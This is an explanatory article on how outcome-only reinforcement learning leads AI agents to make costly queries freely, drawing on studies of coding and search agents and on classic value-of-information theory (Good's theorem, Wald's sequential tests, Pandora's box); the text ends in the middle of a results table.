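# Information-gathering agents trained where acquiring information costs nothing

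## Agents that gather information, and training in which it is free

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps, choosing each one based on the results of earlier steps. Many of these steps, called queries here, serve only to gather information before the agent acts: it searches the web, runs a test, reads a file or asks its user a question. Developers train most agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and is adjusted to favour the behaviour that scored well. The score usually depends only on the final result, so queries carry no penalty during training. When the agent is in use, each query uses somebody's money, time or attention, and some queries do harm.

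A coding agent that has just written a missing function for a program can submit the code immediately or test it first. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of such an agent, MiMo-V2.5, at the Chinese company Xiaomi. The model practised on 5,545 programming tasks, with up to 500 turns per attempt. Hidden tests then ran on the finished code, and the reward was 1 if the code passed and 0 if it failed. Code that passed earned the same reward however many tests the agent had run itself.

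The user of a coding agent does pay for those checks. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 recorded runs of eight openly available models on real software bugs and calculated the cost of every command. One of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, ran another 18 commands after its own tests first passed. Those commands made up 42% of the cost of such runs in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold (the program that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output). In the more elaborate SWE-agent, work after that point made up 66%. In 80 to 87% of these runs in mini-SWE-agent, the model submitted the same code it had when its tests first passed.

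Not all of that money was wasted. The hidden tests still failed in about 30% of the runs in which the agent's own tests had passed, and stopping the agent at its first pass reduced the share of tasks solved by up to 3.9 percentage points. The study also doesn't trace the habit to training. The standard mini-SWE-agent prompt includes an instruction to test edge cases, which must account for some of it. But when Yang and colleagues told the model to submit once the relevant tests passed, the cost fell by only 8.4%.

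### Query, observation, commitment

The agent works in a loop. It reads its context, which contains the task, its own earlier steps and everything its tools have returned, then writes some reasoning and an action. If the action is a query, the environment (the files, search engine or people that the agent deals with) sends back an observation, which joins the context, and the loop repeats. The loop ends when the agent commits, meaning it stops gathering information and gives its answer or takes the action it was preparing. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) writes a complete attempt as a sequence y = (a₁, o₁, …, a_T) of actions and observations, where the last action, a_T, delivers the answer. Training changes the agent's policy, which is the rule by which it picks its next step.

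*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lets a model search while it answers factual questions. When the model writes a search query between two markers, the system pauses generation, looks up the query in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, inserts three passages and lets the model continue. The prompt includes the sentence "You can search as many times as you want."

The hard part for the agent is knowing when to stop gathering information and answer. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) isolates that decision in a small coding task. The agent must read a data file without knowing which characters separate the columns and mark quotations, or how many lines to skip at the top. It can test one of these points, run its code on a guess and look at the output, or answer. The file's name hints at the format. The agent does best to guess when the hint is strong and tests carry a large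 penalty, and to test when the hint is weak and a failed run carries a large penalty. A test is worth running when its value of information (how much better the agent expects to do by deciding after the test than by deciding now) exceeds the penalty for running it.

### How an attempt earns its reward

In each cycle of reinforcement learning, the model makes several complete attempts at a task, called rollouts. These differ because a language model draws its words partly at random. A grader gives each rollout a reward, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model so that the steps in the better rollouts become more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

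"Better" needs a standard of comparison, and a widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), takes it from the other rollouts of the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO for mathematics problems, gives rollout i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is the reward of that rollout and the mean and standard deviation run over the whole group. Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in the rollout receives this same advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that developers often run GRPO with many samples per task for this reason, since a rollout's advantage comes entirely from comparison with its peers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, and Ye and colleagues used 32.

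An invented group of four shows how the tests enter the sum:

| Rollout | Tests run before submitting | Submitted code | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | correct | 1 | +1 |
| B | 6 | correct | 1 | +1 |
| C | 0 | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| D | 2 | wrong | 0 | −1 |

Rollouts A and B receive the same advantage, so training makes every step of B more likely, including its five extra tests, just as it does the single test in A. (Ye and colleagues do not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages would be +0.5 and −0.5, but the ranking would be the same.) If the reward subtracted 0.05 for each test, A's reward would be 0.95 and B's only 0.70, and training could favor A. Without such a penalty, a test that helps once in a hundred attempts is slightly favored across many groups, and nothing in the reward offsets this. In Ye and colleagues' training run, the number of read and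 search calls before the first edit rose from 27.2 to 40.1.

Training on tasks that the model always solves does not correct this. Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* that when all rollouts in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the group. Yet extra checking is most likely to be unnecessary on these tasks. Developers also tend to remove them before training. Ye and colleagues, for example, kept only tasks that a strong model sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

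### Why queries cost nothing in training

An outcome-only reward depends only on whether the final answer or result is correct. Training with such a reward is free-information training, meaning that queries do not lower the reward. Developers have good reasons to use it. Jin and colleagues reward only an exact match between the model's answer and the reference answer. They avoided a learned reward model because large-scale training is sensitive to the form of the reward and because a second model adds computation and complexity. Ye and colleagues keep their tests out of the agent's reach until grading, when they run them on the finished code. The score does not depend on how the agent arrived at the code.

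The discount factor, a standard device in reinforcement learning, can penalize each step by making a reward worth less the later it arrives. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) drops it from the training objective and counts only the final reward of each rollout. Ding and colleagues instead use discounting as the penalty for testing, so each test reduces the reward for a correct answer.

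Many training environments also replace the real tools with substitutes. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* uses a free language model with 8 billion parameters to simulate the whole environment. *Firefly* (2026) describes a simulator that replays recorded outputs of real online services; in evaluation, 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were exact copies of recorded outputs. *MTA-Agent* (2026) stores responses for all five of the agent's tools, which include web search and reading text in images, to avoid paying for the same call twice. *WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026) returns stored results immediately and sends only new requests to the live search engine, to keep a few slow searches from delaying whole groups of rollouts.

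These substitutes cut the developer's bill, but a query is free to the agent whenever the reward leaves out the fee, even if the developer pays full price for a live search. Sathish and colleagues trained their agent, which answers questions about images, for 400 steps, with 32 questions per step, four rollouts per question and at most two text searches per rollout. That allows up to about 100,000 text searches in one training run. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, so that many would cost about $1,000. The developer would pay this from the project's budget, and it would not affect an outcome-only reward.

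Information is not always free in training. In *SCATE* (2026), a system that supervises a coding agent while it writes tests, the reward for each step accounts for the dollar cost of the tokens used. Sathish and colleagues reduce the reward when the agent searches for something the model could answer unaided.

### What queries cost in use

The price of a query is everything it costs, in the same units as the value of the task. Yang and colleagues, for example, write the usefulness of a coding run as λQ − cost, where Q is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, and λ is what a solved task is worth to the user. Their cost covers only the processing of text. A full account may have to include:

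- fees, which Anthropic for one adds to the charge for text when certain tools run on its servers;
- delay, while the user waits for a search or a test to finish;
- a longer context, which the model has to process again at every later step;
- human attention, when the agent puts a question to its user or to a colleague;
- harm to patients, from the radiation of a scan or the bleeding after a biopsy;
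- privacy, when a search request carries personal details to an outside company;
- changes to outside systems, when a trial run alters a live database or sends a real message.

The longer context is the least obvious of these. A model provider can cache the processed form of earlier text, but reading it back still costs something. Yang and colleagues calculate the cost of a run as its uncached input tokens, plus c times the cached ones, plus p times the output tokens, with p = 4 and, in their main analysis, c = 0.1. Suppose an agent with 50,000 tokens of cached context runs one more test, which adds 1,000 new input tokens and takes 200 tokens to write. The step costs 1,000 + 5,000 + 800 = 6,800 units, nearly three quarters of which is for re-reading the cached context. The figure depends on the provider's prices. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text on most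 of its models but only 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.1, which would reduce the cost of the step to 3,050 units.

Searching has hardly any of these drawbacks for an agent trained on stored search results. The results arrive immediately, the request interrupts nobody, and no outside record changes.

### Overuse and underuse

An agent can err by making queries whose expected value is below their price (overuse) or by skipping queries whose expected value is above it (underuse). For example, an agent that reruns an entire test suite after fixing a typo in a comment wastes its user's money, and one that submits an untested change to a payment system exposes the user to a far larger loss.

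Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, use the terms tool overuse and tool underuse in a related sense. They assume that each model has an optimal number of tool calls for each question, which is the smallest number with which it reaches the correct answer. This standard is easy to apply once the answer is known, but it relies on hindsight. A test that confirms good code counts as superfluous, even if there was a 30% chance before the test that the code was wrong. Whether a query was overuse depends on what the agent could know at the time and on the query's price, so it can't be determined by counting calls.

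One agent can make both errors. Sathish and colleagues examined 2,000 attempts by MMSearch-R1, an earlier agent that answers questions about images. It failed to search when it needed to in over 10% of cases and searched needlessly in over 30%. Its reward already penalized searching. A stronger penalty of the same kind might have removed some needless searches, but at the risk of more missed ones. Ordinary evaluations seldom reveal either error because most, as Qian, Su and colleagues (2025) observe in *CostBench*, score whether the agent completes the task and overlook the resources it uses.

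### Free queries under a cap

Nearly all training and testing set-ups limit how many calls an agent may make. A penalty on each call would make every call less worthwhile, including the first, whereas a limit leaves calls free until the agent reaches it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on coding agents that run on compressed models, describes an extreme case. The agent may run code five times and is instructed to always test before answering, but it isn't told about the limit until it reaches it, so it has no reason to save a call for later.

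A cap can still shape what an agent learns. In the scheme of Jin and colleagues, a rollout that reaches the limit without an answer cannot match the reference answer and gets no reward, so training favours policies that finish in time. Each call also takes a place that a more useful one could have filled. This may partly explain why redundant searches and unproductive long rollouts became rarer during a training run with a limit on turns, as *ModalSearcher* (2026) reports. A generous limit has less effect. After training under a cap of 500 turns, the agent of Ye and colleagues averaged between 50 and 123 turns on three outside benchmarks. Even under a tight cap, a CT scan counts the same as a glance at a file, though it costs far more.

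## What a piece of information is worth

Between the 1940s and the 1970s, statisticians and economists worked out how to measure the value of information, mostly for samples, medical tests and research projects. Their formulas apply unchanged to a program deciding whether to run another search. The formulas also show why an agent that isn't penalized for its queries has so little reason to stop.

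### Perfect and sample information

Suppose an agent must choose an action a without knowing the state of the world θ, and let U(a, θ) be the utility of that action in that state, meaning how good the outcome is. If the agent decides now, it can do no better than take the action with the highest expected utility, max_a E[U(a, θ)]. If it could learn θ first, it would take the best action in every state. The difference is the expected value of perfect information:

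EVPI = E_θ[max_a U(a, θ)] − max_a E_θ[U(a, θ)].

Most queries return only a clue x, such as a test result that may be wrong. The agent then takes the action that looks best in light of x, and the gain is the expected value of sample information:

EVSI = E_x[max_a E[U(a, θ) | x]] − max_a E[U(a, θ)].

These definitions go back to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and to work by Ronald Howard in 1966. EVSI is the value of information in the sense used so far. De Neufville's *Information Gathering as a Strategy* explains that EVPI is an upper bound on EVSI. This makes EVPI a useful first check, because a query that costs more than EVPI isn't worth making, however reliable it is.

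A risk-neutral decision maker can measure both the value and the price of information in money. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares two competing measures for cases where attitudes to risk matter. Raiffa and Schlaifer use the increase in expected utility, while Howard uses the most the decision maker should pay for the information. The examples below assume that losses and prices can be added together, so the two measures agree.

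### One test or two

An invented example shows how quickly the value of further tests can fall. A component has a fault with probability 0.2. Missing the fault loses 10, a needless repair loses 2, and the other outcomes lose nothing. A test gives the right result 90% of the time, whether or not there is a fault.

The agent first needs to know how likely a fault must be before a repair makes sense. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 1991) derives the threshold p* = C / (C + B), where C is the loss from acting needlessly and B is the benefit of acting when action is needed. Here p* = 2 / (2 + 10), or 16.7%. The probability of a fault is 20%, so without a test the agent should repair. Repairing has an expected loss of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, compared with 0.2 × 10 = 2 for leaving the component alone. Perfect information would remove the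 whole loss of 1.6, so its expected value (EVPI) is 1.6.

With one test, the agent repairs after a positive result and leaves the component alone after a negative one:

| Result | Probability | Chance of a fault afterwards | Best action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.26 | 69.2% | repair | 0.08 × 2 = 0.16 |
| Negative | 0.74 | 2.7% | leave | 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 |

The total is 0.36, so the test is worth 1.6 − 0.36 = 1.24. Now let the agent always run two tests whose errors are independent:

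| Results | Probability | Chance of a fault afterwards | Best action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.17 | 95.3% | repair | 0.008 × 2 = 0.016 |
| One of each | 0.18 | 20% | repair | 0.144 × 2 = 0.288 |
| Both negative | 0.65 | 0.3% | leave | 0.002 × 10 = 0.020 |

With both tests, the expected loss is 0.324, and the second test is worth only 0.036, less than 3% of the value of the first. If the first result is positive, the second test is worth nothing, because a negative result would only bring the chance of a fault back to 20%, and the agent would still repair. All of the 0.036 comes from cases in which the first result was negative. An agent that runs the second test only in those cases has the same expected loss and uses 1.74 tests on average instead of 2.

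A second test after a positive result is still informative, because it moves the chance of a fault from 69% to either 95% or 20%. But it has no value for this decision, because it can't change what the agent does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) objects on these grounds to the common practice of choosing questions by expected information gain (the expected reduction in uncertainty). That measure ignores the task's reward, so it can rate a question highly even if the answer has no bearing on the task. The paper instead chooses an assistant's clarifying questions by their value.

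Adding a price to each test gives these expected totals:

| Price per test | Never test | Always one test | Always two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.36 | 0.324 |
| 0.1 | 1.60 | 0.46 | 0.524 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.86 | 1.324 |
| 0.7 | 1.60 | 1.06 | 1.724 |
| 1.3 | 1.60 | 1.66 | 2.924 |

An outcome-only reward corresponds to the top row, where always running two tests is the best of the three policies. At any price above 0.638 per test, it is the worst, worse even than never testing. But a single test at 0.638 still saves about 0.60. The best policy depends on the price, and an agent can't learn at which prices to switch policies from a reward that omits the price.

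The figures for two tests also depend on how independent their errors are. A coding agent that misreads its instructions may build the same mistake into both tests. If the tests are always wrong together, the second is worth nothing once the first has been run.

### Testing thresholds

The value of a test also depends on how likely a fault was to begin with. If p is that probability and c the price, an agent that tests and follows the result can expect to lose 0.2 + 0.8p + c. Leaving the component alone loses 10p, and repairing it without a test loses 2(1 − p). The test therefore pays when p lies between (0.2 + c) / 9.2 and (1.8 − c) / 2.8:

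| Price of the test | Lowest prior at which it pays | Highest prior at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 64.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.6% | 46.4% |
| 1.0 | 13.0% | 28.6% |
| 1.33 | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced such limits to medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They call the lower one the testing threshold and the upper one the test-treatment threshold. A doctor should withhold treatment if the patient's probability of disease is below the testing threshold, treat without testing if it is above the test-treatment threshold, and test if it is in between. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment. A riskier test narrows the range between them, just as a higher price does here.

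Even a free test has no value when the prior probability of a fault is below 2.2% or above 64.3%. Below 2.2%, even a positive result leaves the probability under the 16.7% needed to justify a repair. Above 64.3%, even a negative result leaves it over 16.7%. The agent makes the same decision whatever the result, so Heckerman and colleagues assign such a test a value of exactly zero. If the test is free, an ideal agent has no reason to run it or avoid it.

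The thresholds also show why calibration matters. If the test's price is 0.5 and the true fault probability is 20%, an agent that wrongly believes the probability is 5% will skip both the test and the repair, and its expected loss will be 2 instead of 0.86. Telling the agent the exact price of the test would not help, because the mistake is in its estimate of the fault probability.

### Good's theorem

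The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ideal agent never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it acts. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof, which takes only a few lines. Let P(H_i) be the agent's probability for hypothesis i, u_ij the utility of act j if that hypothesis is true, and E_k the possible results of the observation. Define

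f(j, k) = Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij.

This is the part of act j's expected utility that comes from cases in which the result is E_k. An agent that decides now must choose one act for all results, and it expects max_j Σ_k f(j, k). An agent that observes first can choose the best act for each result, and it expects Σ_k max_j f(j, k). For each result, the best act does at least as well as any act fixed in advance. Adding up over the results gives

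Σ_k max_j f(j, k) ≥ max_j Σ_k f(j, k).

The left side minus the right side is EVSI, so EVSI is never negative. It is zero when the same act is best whatever the result, as with the second test when the first is positive.

Torsell traces earlier versions of Good's argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage gave the intuition in one sentence, which Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*: "In short, the person is free to ignore the observation."

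The theorem implies that when gathering information carries no penalty in training, even a perfect reasoner has no reason to skip a query that might change its answer, however small the chance. An agent that runs many tests in training may therefore be acting correctly by the standard its developers set.

### Where the theorem fails

Ahmed and Salow list the proof's assumptions in *Don't Look Now*. The observation must be free in every sense, so it can't take time or use up other opportunities. It must not affect anything the later act's success depends on. The agent must maximize expected utility, revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and expect to keep doing both after the observation. The possible observations must be mutually exclusive, so that the agent learns exactly which one occurred.

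Real agents are most likely to violate the assumption about reasoning. Ahmed and Salow cite work by the economist John Geanakoplos on how free information can hurt people who take signals at face value, forget, or indulge in wishful thinking. In the fault example, if the chance of a fault is only 1%, leaving the component alone loses 0.1 on average. Repairing it whenever the test is positive loses 0.208, more than twice as much, because nearly all of the positives are false alarms. An ideal agent would disregard the result, but that takes skill, and a language model has to work out again at each step which parts of its context to discount.

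Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show a related condition for an assistant that proposes a handful of possible actions and takes the one it rates best. Before the cost of asking is counted, asking a question is never worse than acting at once, provided the assistant considers enough proposals. If it considers too few, then after hearing the answer it may by chance miss a good action that it would have found without asking.

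Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample to Good's theorem involves blurred observation. A clock face has 60 positions and no markings, and an observer can tell where the hand points only to within one position. For 60 cents each, the observer can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd or one that pays $1 if it is even. Before the observer looks, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so neither is worth buying. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the observer buys the bet on even and loses. At every other position, looking also leads the observer to buy the losing bet. Some philosophers reply that people can always tell what their evidence is, which would rule the case out. Ahmed and Salow answer that if Good's theorem depends on such a disputed claim about perception, it isn't the platitude it appears to be.

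In strategic settings, other people respond to what an agent knows. Wheeler describes a game, devised by Martin Osborne, in which two players each earn 2 when neither knows which of two equally likely states holds. If player 2 learns the state and player 1 knows this, player 1 anticipates how player 2 will use the information and switches to a move that protects against it. Player 2 then earns at most 1.5. If player 2 had learned the state secretly, player 1 would not have switched and player 2 would have earned 3.

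Some observations also change the options they are meant to help an agent choose between. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who could first read a summary of the novel's plot. The summary is free and accurate, but reading it spoils the novel. A trial run that alters a live database is a similar case.

Schwarz has a stranger case in which merely choosing to look is the problem. A reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she expected the person to look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she did not. The person thinks either prediction equally likely. Without looking, the person takes the white box and expects $1. Anyone who does look becomes confident of having been predicted to look, and takes the black box. Before the choice, that plan is worth only 50 cents. The weather itself is irrelevant.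 (The calculation assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they bring about.)

The usual defence of Good's theorem, as Wheeler describes it, is that such exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. This seems right for the novel and the database, because neither observation was free if the cost of a query includes the harm it does. The defence is less helpful with the agent that believes false alarms. One could count its mistakes as part of the cost of the test, but that cost would then depend on how well the agent reasons, so nobody could read it off a bill or a list of side effects.

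Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that their counterexamples don't refute: a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. Looking is one way to do this, but it works only if the agent correctly uses what it sees.

### When to stop: Wald's rule

So far the agent has either chosen in advance how many tests to run, or added a second test after seeing the result of the first. The general problem is to decide after every result whether to run another test. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis encountered this question at a US government statistics group at Columbia University, and Abraham Wald then solved a version of it during the Second World War. Wald published the method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

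QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* restates it in terms of beliefs. Let π be the current probability of a fault and J(π) the lowest expected total of losses and prices from here on. With the losses of the fault example,

J(π) = min{10π, 2(1 − π), c + E[J(π′)]},

where π′ is the probability after one more test. The three terms are the expected totals for leaving the component alone, repairing it and testing again. The solution has two thresholds. The agent leaves the component alone when π falls to the lower one, repairs it when π rises to the upper one, and tests as long as π is in between.

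In the fault example, each positive result multiplies the odds of a fault by 9 and each negative result divides them by 9, so only the lead of one kind of result over the other matters. At a price of 0.1 per test, the best policy is to continue until one kind leads by two, which takes 2.4 tests on average. The expected total loss, including the price of the tests, is 0.288, compared with 0.46 for always running one test and 0.524 for always running two. At a price of 0.01, the required lead rises to three and the average number of tests to 3.7. At a price of zero, an ideal agent with an unlimited supply of independent tests never stops, because it can always reduce its expected loss by planning more tests.

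In QuantEcon's simulations, a wrong decision costs 25 and each observation costs 1.25. The decision maker stops when the probability falls to 25.6% or rises to 79.4%. Over 500 simulated cases, the decision maker took 2.82 observations on average and was right 80% of the time. When the cost of an observation doubled, the decision maker took fewer observations and was right less often. Taking fewer observations is the correct response to the higher cost, but it would look like a decline in an evaluation that counted only correct answers. An observation is certainly not worth making once its cost reaches L₀L₁ / (L₀ + L₁), where L₀ and L₁ are the losses from the two kinds of error. This bound is 12.5 in QuantEcon's case and 1.67 in the fault example.

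Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that no test between two simple hypotheses with the same error rates as Wald's rule needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

### Where to look first: Pandora's box

Wald's agent repeats one kind of test, but an agent on a real task chooses among several sources with different prices and different chances of success. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) analyses this choice as a problem of opening boxes. Each closed box i contains an unknown reward x_i and costs c_i to open. The searcher, Pandora, opens as many boxes as she likes, one at a time, then keeps the best reward found.

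Weitzman gives each box a reservation price z_i, which is the sure reward that would make her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If the contents appear immediately, z_i solves

c_i = E[max(x_i − z_i, 0)].

Pandora should always open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and stop once the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. The rule is simple because each reservation price depends only on the box itself.

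Weitzman illustrates it with a company that is considering two technologies for the same purpose and can use only one. Money earns 10% interest per period, so later rewards are worth less.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research | 15 | 20 |
| Duration | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
| Value if it is the only one researched | 55.5 | 19.7 |
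| Reservation price | 55.8 | 58.0 |
| Value of the best plan that starts with it | 55.9 | 56.3 |

The company should start with omega, even though alpha is cheaper, faster and safer and has the higher average reward. If omega yields 240, the company stops searching, and if it yields nothing, alpha is still available. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives a similar example in which a searcher who opens the safer box first will open the other one next regardless of what the first contained, so starting with the safer box never saves the cost of opening the riskier one. With delays, the formula becomes c = βE[max(x − z, 0)] − (1 − β)z, where β is the present value of one unit received when the research ends.

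The rule is simpler still when each source either contains what the agent is looking for or does not. The agent should then start with the source that has the highest probability of success per unit of cost. Suppose a log file has a 50% chance of revealing the cause of a crash and costs 4 to process, while a configuration file has an independent 20% chance and costs 1. The agent should check the configuration file first, because its probability of success per unit of cost is 0.2, compared with 0.125 for the log file. The expected cost of the search is 4.2 in that order and 4.5 in the reverse order.

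Weitzman warns that the rule doesn't generalize easily. The best strategy can become very complicated if opening one box gives clues about the others, as searching related web pages or files does. Limiting the number of boxes also changes the best order. A company that can research only one technology should choose alpha, although without the limit it should start with omega. A developer's cap on an agent's calls can therefore change which query the agent should make first, as well as how many it makes.

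Pandora must also open a box before she can keep its contents, whereas a coding agent can submit code it has never run. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) lets the searcher take one box unopened. This saves the inspection cost, but the box may hold less than expected. The best order for opening boxes and the best time to stop can both differ from those in Weitzman's solution. Ding and colleagues also let a language model take a box unopened in their version of the puzzle.

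### Looking one step ahead

Calculating Weitzman's reservation prices only requires comparing stopping now with opening one more box and then stopping. In most other problems, this shortcut, called myopic or one-step lookahead, can go wrong because it values each query as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. Heckerman and colleagues explain that designers of medical expert systems used it anyway because the number of possible test sequences grows exponentially with the number of tests, making an exact calculation infeasible.

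One-step lookahead usually errs by stopping too early. In the fault example at a price of 0.1, an agent using it runs the first test and then stops, because it values another test at zero after a positive result and at only 0.049 after a negative one. The expected total is 0.46, which Wald's rule would reduce to 0.288. A second test after a positive result is worthless only if the agent must act straight after it. If that second test is negative, the chance of a fault returns to 20%, and a third test is then well worth its price.

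When the prior probability of a fault is low, one-step lookahead can miss a worthwhile sequence of tests by never starting it. Suppose the chance of a fault is 2%. One positive result raises it to 15.5%, still short of the 16.7% that justifies a repair, so one-step lookahead assigns the first test no value and doesn't run it. Two positive results raise the chance to 62%. A plan to test once, and again only if the first result is positive, reduces the expected loss from 0.2 to 0.058 and uses 1.12 tests on average. If each test costs 0.05, the plan saves 0.087 after testing costs.

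Many useful quantities have diminishing returns, meaning each new observation adds less than it would have added earlier. For these, picking the best single observation at each step achieves at least 63% of the best possible total for the same number of observations. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) shows that this guarantee does not apply to the value of information, which lacks diminishing returns even in simple models because an agent may need several observations before it has enough evidence to change its action.

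*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) gives an extreme case, in which two observations are useless separately but decisive together. A program that crashes when exactly one of two settings is on would work this way if each setting were on half the time. Reading either setting alone would leave the chance of a crash at 50%, but reading both would show whether the program will crash.

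Heckerman and colleagues partly remedy this by evaluating tests in groups. If no single test is worth its price, their method ranks the tests by net value and evaluates the top two together, then the top three, and so on. If any group is worth its combined price, the agent runs the top-ranked test and repeats the calculation with the result. For large groups, the method approximates the combined strength of the evidence with a normal distribution, which avoids going through every combination of results. It can still miss a worthwhile group because it only considers groups made up of the top-ranked tests. One-step lookahead is sometimes good enough, though. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study of an expert system for congenital heart disease in which looking only one step ahead did not significantly reduce diagnostic accuracy.

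## What agents learn when only the final answer is rewarded

The value-of-information rule takes a simple form when an answer can only be right or wrong. Let R be the reward for a correct answer, p₀ the agent's chance of being right if it answers now, p₁ its chance after one more call to a tool, and c the price of the call. Answering now has an expected reward of p₀R, and calling first has an expected reward of p₁R − c. The call pays when

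p₁ − p₀ > c / R.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) derives this condition for language models that can either rely on memory or use a tool. With R = 1 and a penalty of 0.05 per call, a call has to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points to be worth making.

### A price of zero

An outcome-only reward sets c to zero, so the condition for making a call becomes p₁ > p₀. Any gain in the chance of success is then enough to justify the call, in line with Good's theorem. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a call that raises the chance of success by 1 in 10,000. Making that call is optimal when c is zero, but a penalty of 0.05 would be 500 times the expected gain.

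If the call makes no difference to the answer, as is usually the case when the agent rereads a file, p₁ equals p₀ and both choices earn the same expected reward. Training then puts no systematic pressure on the agent to make or skip the call, so the model's initial habit can survive or drift at random. An outcome-only reward discourages a call only when the call makes the answer worse.

The argument about tiny gains describes an ideal learner, but real training has to detect the gain from a record of successes and failures. If about half of all rollouts succeed, it takes roughly 50 million rollouts with the call and 50 million without it to reduce the standard error of the difference to 1 in 10,000. The model that Zeng and colleagues evaluated had trained on at most about 410,000 rollouts. Training can't distinguish a gain that small from no gain, so it can't explain a rapid rise in calls.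 A rapid rise suggests that some calls help noticeably. Useless calls in the same rollouts may then become more common too, because training reinforces every step of a successful rollout.

*Learning When to Use Tools*, Srinivasan's student report from Stanford, tests the rule in a toy environment with a tiny neural network instead of a language model. Without a tool, the agent answers 90% of easy tasks correctly, 50% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones. The right tools raise all three to about 100%. The reward was 1 for a correct answer minus 0.01 for each step, so each call barely reduced it. The trained agent averaged 1.32 calls per task, almost the same as the 1.30 of a policy that always uses exactly the right tools. It used tools even on easy tasks, where they add only ten percentage points of accuracy. When Srinivasan subtracted another 0.05 per call, the average fell to 1.00, and nearly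 all of the drop came from easy tasks.

Repeating a call gains the agent nothing and loses it 0.01, the small penalty for each step. This may be why the agent made so few superfluous calls. If only the final answer were rewarded, the agent would get the same reward with or without the repeated call.

### What still limits free calls

Developers limit the length of a rollout as well as the number of calls. *PRIOR* (2026), for example, trains a model that can zoom into images and run code, with at most eight calls and 8,192 tokens per rollout. The text the model writes for each call counts toward such a length limit and leaves fewer tokens for the answer.

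Some search results make the model's answer less accurate. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked the open model GPT-OSS-120B about "Sky Blue". Without a search, the model described the colour and scored 1 for factuality. With a search, it wrote mainly about Coventry City, an English football club with that nickname, and its score fell to 0.58.

Outcome-only training does discourage calls like this one. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) separates the questions that a crop-and-zoom tool helps a model answer from those that the tool causes it to get wrong. Training reduced the errors the tool caused more reliably than it produced lasting gains on questions the model had failed without the tool.

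### A mathematics model with a free Python tool

Zeng and colleagues trained three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. They first trained the models to imitate worked examples, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, with a cap of 16 interpreter calls. The average for the 7-billion-parameter (7B) model rose from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students.

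To judge whether the models made too many calls, Zeng and colleagues estimated the most calls each model had needed to answer correctly before reinforcement learning. All three models exceeded this number during training. But the estimate comes from a weaker version of each model, so the extra calls might have helped with problems the earlier version couldn't solve.

The penalty experiment is a better test. Zeng and colleagues took the trained models and continued training with a new reward. A wrong answer still scored −1, while a correct one scored 1 minus 0.05 for each call. A model with a 50% chance of being right without any calls would now gain from a first call only if it raised that chance above 51.3%. The table gives the 7B model's accuracy, with calls per problem in brackets:

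| Benchmark | Original model | Outcome-only reward | Penalty of 0.05 per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 60.71% (1.5) | 92.34% (2.2) | 92.44% (0.3) |
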